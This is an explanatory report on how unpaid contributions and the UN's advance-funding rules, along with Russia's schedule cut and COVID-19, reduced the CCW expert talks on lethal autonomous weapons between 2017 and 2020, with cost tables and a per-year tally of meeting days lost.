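# CCW funding arrears and the disruption of lethal autonomous weapons talks, 2017–2020

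## What are the CCW talks on autonomous weapons, and who pays for them?

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons because they cause excessive suffering or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Since 2014, governments have met under it in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapons. The term commonly means weapons that can select and attack targets without direct human involvement, though states have not agreed on a definition. The states that have joined the CCW pay for its meetings. In 2017 the money ran short, and the talks on autonomous weapons lost one of the two weeks that states had planned.

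### The treaty and its expert group

The CCW consists of a short framework convention and five protocols, each dealing with one kind of weapon or hazard: fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. By December 2016, it had 123 member states, which the treaty calls High Contracting Parties, according to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016). Angela Kane, a former head of disarmament at the UN, wrote for the Carnegie Council that this structure is flexible because states could add a protocol on autonomous weapons. The drawback, she wrote, is that the CCW works by consensus, so a single objecting state can block a decision, whereas the UN General Assembly decides by majority.

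Member states decide administrative matters by consensus, as they do legal ones. At an annual meeting, replaced every fifth year by a larger review conference, they settle what subjects to discuss, for how many days and on what budget. Any one government can block these decisions, so a state in debt could veto a penalty for debtors.

In 2013 member states asked the chair of their annual meeting to convene an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes the meeting's mandate to "discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area. The experts met for four days in May 2014, and meetings of about a week followed in 2015 and 2016. Attendance rose from 87 states to 90 and then 94, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of non-governmental organisations that seeks a ban. The chairs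 wrote the meetings' reports under their own responsibility, and the other states only took note of them. But the 2016 meeting agreed on recommendations for the next stage, including creating a formal expert group.

In December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference made the talks formal by creating a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Such groups usually have a limited membership elsewhere in the UN system, but this one was open to every member state. The conference gave it ten days of meetings in 2017, appointed Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India as chair and told it to report to that year's annual meeting. When member states renewed the mandate a year later, they required the group to adopt its report by consensus.

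The original 2017 timetable made the date of the first session depend on finances. The session would run from 24 to 28 April if "all of the financial and budgetary conditions" were met by 1 March, and otherwise from 21 to 25 August. The second session was set for 13 to 17 November.

### What a session costs

Most of the cost of a CCW meeting is language work. Delegates speak and read in the UN's six official languages, which means teams of interpreters in the room and translators for the documents. The conference adopted a cost estimate for the new group along with its mandate. A later one, the United Nations' *Estimated Costs 2024 Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2023), breaks down the price of ten, fifteen and twenty days of meetings in US dollars:

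| Item | 10 days | 15 days | 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation and meeting servicing | 185,600 | 278,400 | 371,200 |
| Translation of documents | 51,200 | 51,200 | 51,200 |
| Sound technicians and recording | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
| Secretary, document control, accounting, webcast and equipment | 65,100 | 80,000 | 94,900 |
| Contingency of 5 percent | 15,500 | 21,100 | 26,700 |
| **Total** | **325,400** | **442,700** | **560,000** |

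The figures include a 13 percent charge for the UN's administrative support. Interpretation and servicing make up 57 percent of the ten-day total. There is no separate line for rooms. The three totals are unchanged in the United Nations' *Estimated Costs 2026 Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2025).

In the table, each additional week costs US$117,300, so about US$90,800 of the ten-day budget does not depend on the number of days. At these prices, cancelling one of the two weeks halves the negotiating time but saves only a little over a third of the budget.

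Member states' contributions also pay the salaries of the CCW's secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, which had two staff members in 2016. The United Nations (2025) put the unit's staff costs for 2026 at US$620,900, nearly twice the cost of the expert group's ten days of meetings.

### How states divide the bill

The starting point is the UN scale of assessments, the table of percentages by which the General Assembly divides the UN's own expenses among its members, largely according to their capacity to pay. Some UN members have not joined the CCW, so the percentages of those that have do not add up to 100, and the UN adjusts them upwards to cover the whole cost:

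*contribution = cost of the meeting × (the state's UN rate ÷ the sum of the rates of all states charged)*

No state that receives a bill pays less than US$100, a floor that helps to cover the expense of collecting the money.

Brazil, whose debts later became central to the dispute, had a UN rate of 3.823 percent for 2016 to 2018. At the 2024 price of US$325,400 for ten days, its share would be 325,400 × 3.823 ÷ 97, or about US$12,800. This calculation assumes that the states charged together account for 97 percent of the UN scale, which is reasonable because the ten largest contributors to the UN all belong to the CCW. If they accounted for the full 100 percent, Brazil's share would be US$12,440. The United States, at 22 percent, would owe about US$73,800. A state on the UN's minimum rate of 0.001 percent would owe US$3.35 by the formula, so it would pay the minimum charge of US$100. These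 figures only illustrate scale, since they combine a 2024 price with older rates, but the sums are very small by the standards of government spending.

Member states set down the detailed rules in November 2017, in a package of financial measures that followed the cancellation and is recorded in the United Nations' *Final report* (2017) on that year's annual meeting. States that have joined the treaty must contribute whether or not they send a delegation. States outside the CCW that attend as observers must also pay, but the UN invoices them after the meeting, so their money cannot help to get it started.

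Invoices must go out by the last day of the preceding year or within 30 days of the budget's adoption, whichever is later. A meeting can take place only if funds equal to its full budget are in the account at least 90 days before it opens. Member states had already acknowledged this 90-day requirement in December 2016, in the same document that created the expert group, and had promised to pay as soon as their invoices arrived.

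The two deadlines left very little time for payment in 2017. The review conference adopted the group's budget on 16 December 2016. Under the invoicing rule that states later agreed, bills could have gone out as late as 15 January 2017, nine days before the 90-day mark for a session on 24 April, and few finance ministries pay an international invoice that quickly. The conference's own cut-off of 1 March was later, but still only about ten weeks after the budget decision. For the fallback session on 21 August, the 90-day mark was 23 May. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2017) reported that the chair of the annual meeting announced on 30 May that this session would not take place.

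### Why the UN does not cover a shortfall

UN staff run CCW meetings in UN conference rooms, but the UN does not use its regular budget to cover funding gaps, even of a few tens of thousands of dollars. All UN members contribute to this core budget, while the CCW is a separate treaty with a separate membership, so using the budget for the CCW would mean charging states that never joined the treaty. In a cost note for the 2011 review conference, the United Nations (2011) stated that the activities "shall have no financial implication for the regular budget" and that states should therefore pay their shares once the assessment notices arrived.

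The UN's regular budget has a reserve that the CCW lacked. Under Regulation 3.1 of the *Financial Regulations and Rules* (United Nations, 2013), the UN may finance approved spending from a Working Capital Fund while it waits for members' contributions. Members advance the money for this fund (Regulation 4.2), and the UN repays the fund as contributions come in (Regulation 4.3), so late payment need not stop the work straight away. Spending that does not fit within the approved budget must normally wait until the General Assembly provides the money (Regulation 2.11). The Regulations also allow for trust funds and special accounts outside the core budget (Regulation 4.13), each with a clearly defined purpose and limits (Regulation 4.14). None of these provisions entitles an outside treaty to an advance from the UN's reserve.

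For work outside its regular budget, the UN needs the money before it commits resources. The president of the Mine Ban Convention's 2019 review conference explained in the United Nations' *Financial predictability and sustainability of UN assessed contributions* (2019) that the money is due at least three months before a meeting, when officials check whether enough has arrived. The Mine Ban Convention is a separate treaty from the CCW, but its meetings depend on the same UN services, and the president observed that all the disarmament conventions based in Geneva faced similar problems.

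### Umoja and the end of internal transfers

The rule was old, but it began to stop meetings only around 2016. The Arms Control Association's *As 2020 Dawns, Disarmament Treaties Face Financial Hardship* describes how treaty bodies ran up deficits for years and moved money internally to cover them. They could use a contribution meant for one purpose to pay for another until the missing money arrived. This became harder late in 2015, when the UN introduced Umoja, a central computer system for managing its finances, staff and other resources that restricted transfers between budget lines.

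In April 2017, the arms control researcher Jean-Pascal Zanders explained on the blog Arms Control Law how Umoja restricts spending. Every expense, however small, needs a budget line with money in it. Officials cannot lend money from one line to another, even for a few weeks, so staff go unpaid if the salary line is empty, even when the interpretation line is full. If the lines for a meeting are short of money, its organisation stalls. Zanders was writing about the Biological Weapons Convention, another treaty that the UN's disarmament office in Geneva administers, but he also quoted a 2016 report by the CCW's support unit. The unit wrote that UN rules had always required money in advance, but were now being enforced through Umoja and new international accounting standards for public bodies. The secretariat could no longer convene a meeting or renew a staff contract until it had the cash and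 earlier arrears were settled.

States described this a little differently. The CCW's review conference attributed the 90-day requirement to "recently implemented" accounting practices, and the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention spoke of new financial procedures. The support unit's version explains more because it covers both the long years of deficits and the sudden halt. Governments had grown used to unpaid bills having no visible consequence. According to Zanders, there was serious doubt a few weeks before the December 2016 conference that it could take place, and the support unit had to arrange two briefings on the finances.

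### Arrears, late payment and the missing reserve

Descriptions of the crisis often conflate three problems that have different remedies. One is arrears, which are contributions from earlier years that a state still has not paid. Arrears leave a lasting shortfall because the UN has already spent the money on meetings. An accounting practice increased that shortfall. The Mine Ban president explained that when a meeting cost less than estimated, the UN returned the difference as credits to the states that had paid in full, while the other states' debts remained on its books.

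Late payments are owed for the current year, while arrears are owed for earlier years. A state that pays its whole contribution in October has no arrears at the end of December, but its money arrives too late for a session in August. The Mine Ban Convention's accounts show that on 18 September 2019 states owed it US$108,944 for that year, some of which would probably arrive within months, and US$177,595 for earlier years. The convention's billing also favoured states that paid late. A state that waited until the accounts closed was invoiced for the actual cost, which was usually lower than the estimate that punctual states had paid.

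A reserve would have helped with late payments, but the CCW had none in 2017. Its members did not agree to set up their own voluntary Working Capital Fund until 2019. With enough money in such a fund, the UN could have held a session in August and repaid the advance when contributions arrived in the autumn. The fund would not solve the problem of arrears that are never paid, because it could not recover the money it advanced and would eventually run out if it kept covering them.

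## Why was the first 2017 session cancelled, and who owed the money?

With no reserve to draw on, the CCW began 2017 short of cash. Pakistan had presided over the CCW's review conference in December 2016. In October 2017, Farukh Amil, a Pakistani ambassador, told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that the conference had gone ahead only after "drastic cost-cutting measures" (United Nations, *First Committee 17th meeting*, 2017). He blamed unpaid contributions and accumulated arrears, and warned that the problem was becoming more acute.

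### From April to August to November

On 1 March, the deadline for meeting the financial conditions of an April session, Matthew Rowland, the British ambassador who was to chair the 2017 annual meeting, wrote to member states asking for their arrears and their 2017 contributions. *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament* (2017), an article on Jean-Pascal Zanders's blog The Trench, quotes the letter. At that point the CCW had only enough money to employ the staff of its Implementation Support Unit, who were organising the session, until the end of April. The session was due to end on 28 April. It was moved to the fallback dates of 21 to 25 August.

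Rowland kept warning of cancellations, but in April he apparently expected to lose the November session. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2017) reported this in a letter of 26 April to Brazil's foreign minister, Aloysio Nunes, and still invited Brazil to take part in August. Five weeks later, the August session had been cancelled instead. The deadlines probably explain the change. Under the 90-day rule, the money for August was due by 23 May and the money for November by 15 August, so cancelling the August session allowed twelve more weeks for contributions to arrive. It also preserved the session closest to the annual meeting, to which the group had to report.

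A United Nations calendar entry, *CCW* (2017), lists a two-hour meeting on the treaty's finances for the afternoon of 30 May. Rowland announced the cancellation of the first 2017 session that day, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Diplomatic Efforts to Address Killer Robots Falter* (2017). Accounts that place the cancelled session in May mistakenly give it the date of this announcement.

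In a letter on 6 June, Rowland wrote that the November session would take place if there was enough money (Schmitt 2017, *Money Woes Curtail 'Killer Robot' Talks*). In a second letter, on 6 July, he circulated proposals for repairing the treaty's finances in a "non-paper", the diplomatic term for an informal discussion document. Davis and Verbruggen describe these proposals in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a chapter on 2017 for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They mention expert group meetings "planned for April and August", which could suggest that states lost two sessions, but they explain a page later that these were alternative dates for a single session.

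The shortage also affected CCW work unrelated to autonomous weapons. Amil told the committee that the 2017 expert meetings on Amended Protocol II, which covers mines and booby-traps, and on Protocol V, which covers explosive remnants of war, had not taken place because of a lack of funds. The support unit was affected as well. In a report on a biological weapons meeting that December, BWPP, a civil society network, noted that staff contracts had not been renewed because of the CCW's financial difficulties.

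### What Brazil and other states owed

States owed the CCW US$564,698, according to a UN summary of 31 March 2017 that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots cited in its letter to Nunes. Brazil owed US$238,906 of this, or 42 percent, and had last paid its CCW contributions in 2010. If its debt covered the seven annual bills from 2011 to 2017, it averaged about US$34,000 a year.

The UN reported these debts together with those to the Biological Weapons Convention, the Mine Ban Convention and the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Zanders gave the combined total and the figures for the Biological Weapons Convention in The Trench's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament (2)*. All amounts below are in US dollars as of 31 March 2017.

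| Treaty | Total outstanding | Brazil's debt | Brazil's debt as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | 564,698 | 238,906 | 42% |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 188,631 | 298,459 | 158% |
| All four treaties | 929,112 | 652,657 | 70% |

Brazil could owe the biological weapons treaty more than the entire shortfall because the shortfall was a net figure, in which some states' overpayments offset part of what others owed. If the UN calculated the combined total the same way, 70 percent overstates Brazil's share of the unpaid bills.

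The campaign gave a higher figure in a press release on 30 May, which said Brazil owed 86 percent of the debts to four disarmament treaties. The release cited the UN's official summary but did not date it. *Killer robot talks cancelled*, a statement by PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that helped found the campaign, repeats the figure.

The 70 and 86 percent figures most likely differ because they are from different dates. *News from 2017* (2017), from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), shows that UNODA announced a new summary for the end of each month, so by 30 May the campaign could have used the figures for 30 April. If Brazil still owed US$652,657, a share of 86 percent implies a total of about US$759,000. The total would then have fallen by some US$170,000 in a month as other states paid their bills, raising Brazil's share without adding to its debt. The biological weapons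 treaty had already seen a similar change, when its shortfall halved between the end of February and the end of March while Brazil's debt stayed the same. Neither the campaign nor PAX gives the April totals, which would confirm this explanation or rule it out.

Both percentages are a poor guide to the CCW's own difficulties, because they include Brazil's large debt to the biological weapons treaty. In the CCW, other states together owed US$325,792, more than Brazil owed. The campaign's letter called them "a handful" of states without naming any. Some of the money may have been late payments for 2017 rather than arrears, since the UN drew up the balance only three months into the year.

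In November 2018 Australia told the annual meeting that some member states were still failing to pay, but it did not name them (Australian Mission in Geneva, *CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties*, 2018). UNODA's *Financial Matters* directs readers to a dashboard of current payments by country and mentions a restricted area for governments. Neither source gives individual states' debts for 2018 to 2020, so it is unclear whether or when Brazil cleared its CCW arrears in those years.

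Brazil's reasons for not paying are equally obscure. Benoni Belli, a policy planner at its foreign ministry, told Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, on Twitter that "other payments will be made this year", according to The Trench, but this did not explain the arrears. Zanders had reason to doubt the promise. Brazilian officials had indicated in the summer of 2016 that money was coming for the biological weapons treaty, yet The Trench found no reduction in that debt by February 2017. Brazil had paid that treaty in part or not at all in almost every year since 2001, during strong economic growth as well as recession, so a tight budget in 2017 cannot explain arrears that old.

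### Did Brazil cause the cancellation?

On paper, payment by either Brazil or the other debtors could have funded the lost week. At 2024 prices, a second week of meetings adds US$117,300 to the expert group's budget, while a five-day session budgeted on its own, including fixed costs, would come to US$208,100. Brazil's CCW debt was about twice the first amount and enough to cover the second. The other debtors together also owed enough to cover either amount.

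The comparison overstates what a payment from either group would have achieved, because money paid to the CCW did not automatically go to the August session. The same contributions had to cover the treaty's staff, the two protocol expert meetings and the November conferences. Much of the debt also dated from earlier years, when the meetings had gone ahead without the money. And if states had to settle all earlier arrears first, as the support unit had written in 2016, a payment from Brazil alone would not have been enough.

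Brazil had paid nothing since 2010, yet the informal meetings on autonomous weapons still took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The debts stopped a meeting in 2017 because the funding rules were enforced more strictly with the arrival of Umoja.

Davis and Verbruggen also blame the combination of states' outstanding debts and the UN's payment system. The campaign's press release of 30 May instead stressed the failure of several states, "most notably Brazil", to pay their dues. The two accounts are closer than they look, because the campaign's April letter had passed on Rowland's view that the problem was late payments by Brazil and others, combined with Umoja. The campaign had little reason to discuss accounting software in a press release meant to shame a debtor.

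By the end of the year, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots seemed less sure that money was the only cause. *2017* (2017), its review of what it called a "lost year" for diplomacy, described the cancellation as "ostensibly" due to lack of funds. The review offered no other cause, and the financial record is enough to explain the cancellation.

There is also no sign that Brazil withheld its dues to obstruct the talks. It had supported the creation of the expert group, and its ambassador had chaired a session on ethics at the first informal meeting in 2014. Brazil's arrears contributed to the cancellation, but in November 2017 it called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, as did Iraq and Uganda, bringing the campaign's list of supporters to 22.

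### Reactions to the lost session

Campaigners argued that governments should not treat the CCW's troubles as a reason to wait. Wareham said in the press release that if the treaty could not act, "nations must find other ways to maintain the momentum toward a ban". The campaign also challenged member states to save money without cancelling important meetings. The states had no agreed procedure for running a cheaper session when funds fell short until they adopted one in November.

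Industry figures made their own appeal on 21 August, the day the session would have opened, in an open letter to the CCW published by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. Davis and Verbruggen count 116 signatories, while the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counts 126 founders and directors of robotics and AI companies from 28 countries, including Elon Musk of Tesla and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind. The letter called for renewed efforts in the discussions and drew attention to the cancelled Geneva session, but Rowland had announced the cancellation almost twelve weeks earlier, and the 90-day deadline for the November session had also passed.

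Governments expressed regret in more measured terms. In October, many noted at the General Assembly's disarmament committee that the expert group had still not met, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Outreach at the UN in New York*. Amandeep Singh Gill, the group's chair, listed adequate funding among the conditions for progress.

### Five days in November

The group met from 13 to 17 November, for five days instead of ten. The campaign counted 91 participating states. *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems* (Teicher, 2025), an account by an adviser to the ICT4Peace Foundation, gives 86. Both figures are close to the attendance at the earlier informal meetings, so the cancellation does not appear to have discouraged governments from attending.

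Gill's "food-for-thought" paper, dated 4 September, gave delegations ten weeks to consider the issues before they met. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2017) shows the resulting agenda, which was crowded for a one-week meeting: a general exchange of views; panels on technology, military effects, law and ethics; a discussion of questions that cut across these subjects; a debate on Gill's paper; and a session on the way ahead.

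In Davis and Verbruggen's summary of the panels, the technology experts disagreed about how fast artificial intelligence would develop and how hard it would be to make reliable, but they agreed that a ban on autonomous weapons would be unlikely to interfere with peaceful uses. In the military discussion, experts and states widely accepted that people must keep some form of control over weapons, especially over selecting and engaging targets, but they could not agree on what "meaningful human control" would require. Some states also saw risks that human control alone would not remove.

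States agreed only on basic points in the legal panel. All accepted that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to autonomous weapons, but they disagreed about whether international human rights law does. Most considered national legal reviews of new weapons useful, but there was no consensus that they would be sufficient.

The group adopted a report. According to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*, the group concluded, among other things, that states remain responsible for deploying any new weapon in armed conflict and that its work should not hamper civilian research. It also called for more work on how people and machines interact in the use of these weapons.

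Gill regretted in his summary that 18 months had passed without a formal discussion of the subject. The cancellation accounts for only part of that gap, which began after the last informal meeting in the spring of 2016. A session on the August dates would have shortened it by 12 weeks, and one on the April dates by 29. The remaining year or so was due to the states' own timetable, because they did not create the expert group until December 2016 and planned no session before April 2017.

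According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2018), the group recommended ten days of meetings for 2018, and the annual meeting agreed on 24 November. States again set alternative dates in case the money was late. According to the United Nations, an April session depended on meeting the financial conditions by 1 February. In December, CCW office-holders announced that they would bring the session forward to February, but in January Gill restored the original dates of 9 to 13 April and 27 to 31 August. The campaign, which had wanted more than ten days and a mandate to negotiate, criticised states for merely renewing the existing mandate.

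### Disagreements older than the shortfall

The main issue left unresolved in November was a working definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2016 review conference had put this at the top of the group's agenda, along with identifying the weapons' characteristics. Gill steered the discussion away from it because earlier talks had repeatedly stalled over it. Many states proposed adopting a definition anyway, but they again failed to agree on one.

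Gill attributed the failure to a dispute over scope. States disagreed about whether a definition should include weapons already in service, cover defensive systems as well as offensive ones, and separate fully autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones. Some thought it too early to define anything. These choices would determine which existing arsenals a future rule might affect, so governments had reasons to hold out. A second week would have given them more time to explain their positions and perhaps to narrow the technical points, but it would not have removed those reasons.

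Participants also disagreed about what the talks should produce. The campaign wanted a ban, the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than 100 mostly developing countries, proposed a new legally binding instrument, and France and Germany suggested a political declaration. Davis and Verbruggen report that a majority of states wanted to start developing political and legal responses, but that a few, most notably the United States and Russia, considered this premature. Russia had openly opposed creating the expert group in 2016, although it did not block the decision. Under the consensus rule, those few states could block a move to negotiations however many days the group met.

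## Did lack of money also cut the talks in 2019 and 2020?

The expert group lost meeting days to unpaid contributions only in 2017. In 2018 it met for all ten of its planned days. For 2019 member states agreed on seven days instead of ten, apparently because Russia insisted. In 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic prevented one of two sessions. A shortfall in the UN's own budget did disrupt the CCW's annual meeting in November 2019.

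### Ten days in 2018

In 2018 the group held both its April and August sessions, again with Gill as chair. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a SIPRI chapter on that year by Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen, reports that no CCW meeting was cancelled for financial reasons, although the treaty's unstable finances remained a main subject of debate.

Gill now approached the disputed definition indirectly, by offering four ways to identify the weapons at issue. States could set aside irrelevant features, or compile a master list and test each feature against technical, legal and security criteria. They could also start from the kinds of decision that people hand over to machines, or from the consequences they wanted to achieve or avoid. Delegations did not choose any of these. Gill also presented a diagram of the points at which people can control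 a weapon, from research and testing to deployment and use. States added political direction before these stages and assessment after them. Boulanin and colleagues found that, as in 2017, states agreed on the need for human control but not on its kind or degree.

States disagreed most over what to do about the weapons. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists the earlier proposals for a treaty and a political declaration, along with better application of existing law and the view that no new legal measures were needed. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty that would guarantee meaningful human control over a weapon's critical functions. Acheson's *Mind the downward spiral* (2018), written for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, reports that Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United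 States blocked anything beyond further discussion.

The August session had a full week, but its last day still ran past 1 a.m. on Saturday. Acheson describes confusion on the Friday as delegates realised they were expected to negotiate principles that could shape later work. They agreed on ten "possible guiding principles" and recommended keeping the existing mandate.

### Russia and the seven days of 2019

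The group also recommended ten days of meetings for 2019. Its report mentions a proposal to "rationalise" the schedule to five days but doesn't name the state that proposed it. UNODA's document list for the November 2018 annual meeting includes a budget based on five days.

At that annual meeting, some states asked for 20 days to make faster progress, while others pointed to the cost for delegations. The meeting settled on seven days, five in March and two in August. Boulanin and colleagues write that the reduction came "at the insistence of Russia". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Fragile diplomatic talks on killer robots limp forward* (2018) also blames Russia alone and describes seven days as less than the minimum the CCW needed to remain credible. Both accounts come from observers. The United Nations' *Rapport final* (2019) on the next annual meeting summarizes the decision and gives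 the number of days, but doesn't name any country.

It is unclear whether Russia appealed to cost, because neither Boulanin and colleagues nor the campaign explains why Russia wanted fewer days. The list of speakers in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* shows that Russia took part in the debate on finances and spoke 14 times during the adoption of the final report, more often than any other delegation, but the list does not summarise the speeches.

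If lack of money did contribute to the cut, the savings were small. At 2024 prices, removing three days would save about US$70,000, divided among more than 120 member states. A state with Brazil's UN assessment rate for 2016 to 2018 would have saved less than US$3,000, and Russia's rate was lower. Travel was a more serious expense for some governments, but the new schedule still required their experts to come to Geneva twice. In August, delegates had discussed holding a single two-week meeting, which would have been cheaper for people travelling from capitals and kept all ten days.

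Russia's other positions at the November meeting suggest a political motive for shortening the expert group's schedule. Russia blocked the consensus needed to open negotiations on autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. Boulanin and colleagues report that it also blocked proposals to keep incendiary weapons on the agenda for 2019, with some support from China and Cuba. This evidence is circumstantial, but a political motive explains the decision better than a saving of a few thousand dollars.

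### The eleven guiding principles

Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia chaired the group in 2019, when it met from 25 to 29 March and on 20 and 21 August. States also held several days of informal consultations, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The group's main product that year was a revised list of guiding principles, which kept the ten from 2018 and added one. The annual meeting endorsed the list in November.

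Five of the eleven concern law and responsibility:

- International humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons systems, including autonomous ones.
- People remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine.
- Interaction between people and machines should ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law. This is the principle added in 2019, and it makes the necessary degree of interaction depend on factors such as the setting and the weapon's capabilities.
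- States must ensure accountability for new weapons, including through a responsible human chain of command.
- States must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances.

Two more deal with safety. States that develop or acquire such weapons should consider physical security, hacking, proliferation and the risk that terrorists could obtain them. States should also assess risks when they design, test or deploy any weapon that uses emerging technology.

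The other four principles guide policy. States should consider how the technology could help them comply with the law, should not treat it as if it had human attributes, and should not adopt measures that hamper peaceful uses. The last principle is that the CCW is an appropriate framework for the subject.

These principles are not a treaty, and the group affirmed them without prejudging the outcome of later discussions. In *Struggling for meaning at the CCW*, a commentary for campaign member Article 36, Brehm doubted that the principles would influence weapons development, because they neither commit states to particular conduct nor set out a shared purpose. The principle on human-machine interaction, for example, accommodated disagreement by requiring compliance with the law, which all states already accepted, without defining the minimum human control that a weapon must have.

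The shortened August session left the group two days to finish its report. Acheson (2019), in *The CCW is still standing, but to what end?*, describes an intense late-night debate that produced a mostly agreed text but left the annual meeting to decide the number of meeting days for the next two years. The shorter schedule probably added to the pressure, although the five-day session of August 2018 had also ended after midnight.

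The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported that states at the November meeting broadly agreed that the expert group needed more time after its seven days in 2019. But neither the campaign nor Acheson names a specific agreement that states would have reached with the three missing days.

### Alarms and silent microphones in November 2019

The annual meeting took place from 13 to 15 November 2019. Khalil Hashmi chaired it. He had replaced Farukh Amil, the Pakistani ambassador who warned about the CCW's debts in 2017. When the talks ran past the end of the working day, screens and microphones went off and an alarm sounded. Ambassadors had to shout their speeches across the hall, according to the Reuters report *Lights out for multilateralism?* (Farge and Mantovani, 2019).

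In an interview for Reuters' accompanying video, *Lights out for multilateralism?* (2019), Hashmi said that the interpreters left at 6:10 p.m., the sound engineer left 15 or 20 minutes later, and the alarm went off at around 6:30. He later learned that opening the main doors from inside the room had set it off. His explanation agrees with Brehm, who calls it a burglar alarm, whereas Farge and Mantovani present it as a signal that delegates had exceeded new limits on the length of meetings.

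The limits were part of emergency savings at UN centres including Geneva and New York. By mid-December, these savings were in their third month. The UN was short US$768 million, or 27 percent of its US$2.85 billion general budget for 2019, because 51 countries had not paid all their fees. Corinne Momal-Vanian, head of conference management at the UN in Geneva, confirmed that her department was using fewer interpreters and sound technicians. The UN also closed lifts and escalators, turned down radiators and dimmed the lights in corridors.

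This crisis was separate from the CCW's own arrears, though the two are easily confused, partly because Brazil was behind on its payments to both the CCW and the UN's general budget. The general budget's shortfall was more than a thousand times the US$564,698 that states owed the CCW in March 2017. The savings affected UN centres as a whole, so full payment of CCW dues would probably not have prevented them. They reduced evening services at the annual meeting but did not remove any days from the expert group's schedule.

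Farge and Mantovani also mention speculation that the UN intended the inconvenience to make diplomats press their governments for money. UN officials denied this and said the savings were necessary. Hashmi urged states to pay, saying financial constraints should not hold important UN business "hostage".

Brehm puts more of the blame on the delegates. She criticises a tendency to take pride in poor time management, with talks continuing into the small hours without interpretation or microphones. Both explanations can be true, since the UN's rules determined when services stopped and the delegates then had to work without them because they had not finished on time.

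A separate complaint was that states negotiated the meeting's final report behind closed doors, in small rooms without interpretation, while the plenary hall stood empty. Acheson calls this decision unprecedented and reports that it excluded civil society and that several governments objected, but does not attribute it to the UN's cash crisis. Because the negotiations were closed and the UN had not yet released the final report, Acheson could not guarantee an accurate account of what states had agreed. The Reuters report says that Hashmi reached a limited agreement after gathering participants in a "huddle", which may have been part of the same negotiation, but it does not mention a decision to exclude observers.

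### The 2020 mandate and the pandemic

Member states restored the expert group's ten-day schedule for 2020 and gave it between ten and twenty days in 2021, with the exact number to be settled at the next annual meeting. According to the United Nations, the mandate applied only if the CCW's financial situation allowed. States scheduled the 2020 sessions for 22 to 26 June and 10 to 14 August, with Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia as chair.

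The group was to agree on recommendations for clarifying, considering and developing "aspects of the normative and operational framework" for these weapons. It would use the guiding principles, its earlier conclusions and further work on legal, technological and military questions. It would report to the 2020 annual meeting and again to the review conference in December 2021.

The wording allowed states with different aims to support the same mandate. Brehm wrote that it left room for initiatives "pointing in radically different directions". Most states that spoke on the issue supported developing a framework, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, while Russia and the United States continued to oppose both a treaty and political measures.

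Reaching Critical Will's *2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* attributes the cancellation of the June 2020 meeting to COVID-19. States and civil society groups were instead invited to submit written comments on the eleven principles by 1 August. The first session took place from 21 to 25 September. Organisers had moved the second to 2–6 November, but the pandemic forced another postponement.

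The CCW had enough money for at least one week of talks in 2020, since the September session took place. It is less certain that it could also have paid for the November week, but Reaching Critical Will mentions no shortage, and the pandemic was enough to stop the meeting.

### Meeting days from 2017 to 2020

The table compares the expert group's recommendations with the days that member states agreed and the days the group met. It excludes informal consultations.

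| Year | Recommended by the group | Agreed by member states | Held | Lost against ten days | Cause of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | None, as the group did not yet exist | 10 | 5 (13–17 November) | 5 | Unpaid contributions and the requirement for cash in advance |
| 2018 | 10 | 10 | 10 (9–13 April, 27–31 August) | 0 | None |
| 2019 | 10 | 7 | 7 (25–29 March, 20–21 August) | 3 | Annual meeting's decision, attributed to Russia |
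| 2020 | Left to the annual meeting | 10 | 5 (21–25 September) | 5 | COVID-19 pandemic |
| **Total** | | **37** | **27** | **13** | |

The group met for 27 days from 2017 to 2020, 13 fewer than the standard of ten days a year. Unpaid contributions and the rules on advance funding account for five of the 13 lost days, or 38 percent. The pandemic accounts for another five, and the decision on the 2019 schedule for the other three.

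These shares depend on the standard used. If the count includes only days that states had agreed to hold, the loss falls to ten days, five from the funding problem and five from the pandemic, and the shorter 2019 schedule no longer counts as a loss. Measured against the 20 days that some governments wanted for 2019, that year's shortfall would be 13 days, more than the total lost to the funding problem and the pandemic.

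## What did states do about the debts, and did it work?

Member states agreed on financial measures in 2017, 2019 and 2022. They had bills sent earlier, tied spending to what the UN could expect to collect and created a small reserve for the secretariat's salaries, but they never introduced a penalty for debtors. By the end of October 2023, states had paid about 94 percent of that year's contributions, and every meeting had gone ahead. Some of the money still arrived later than the treaty's rules required.

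### Earlier bills and public accounts

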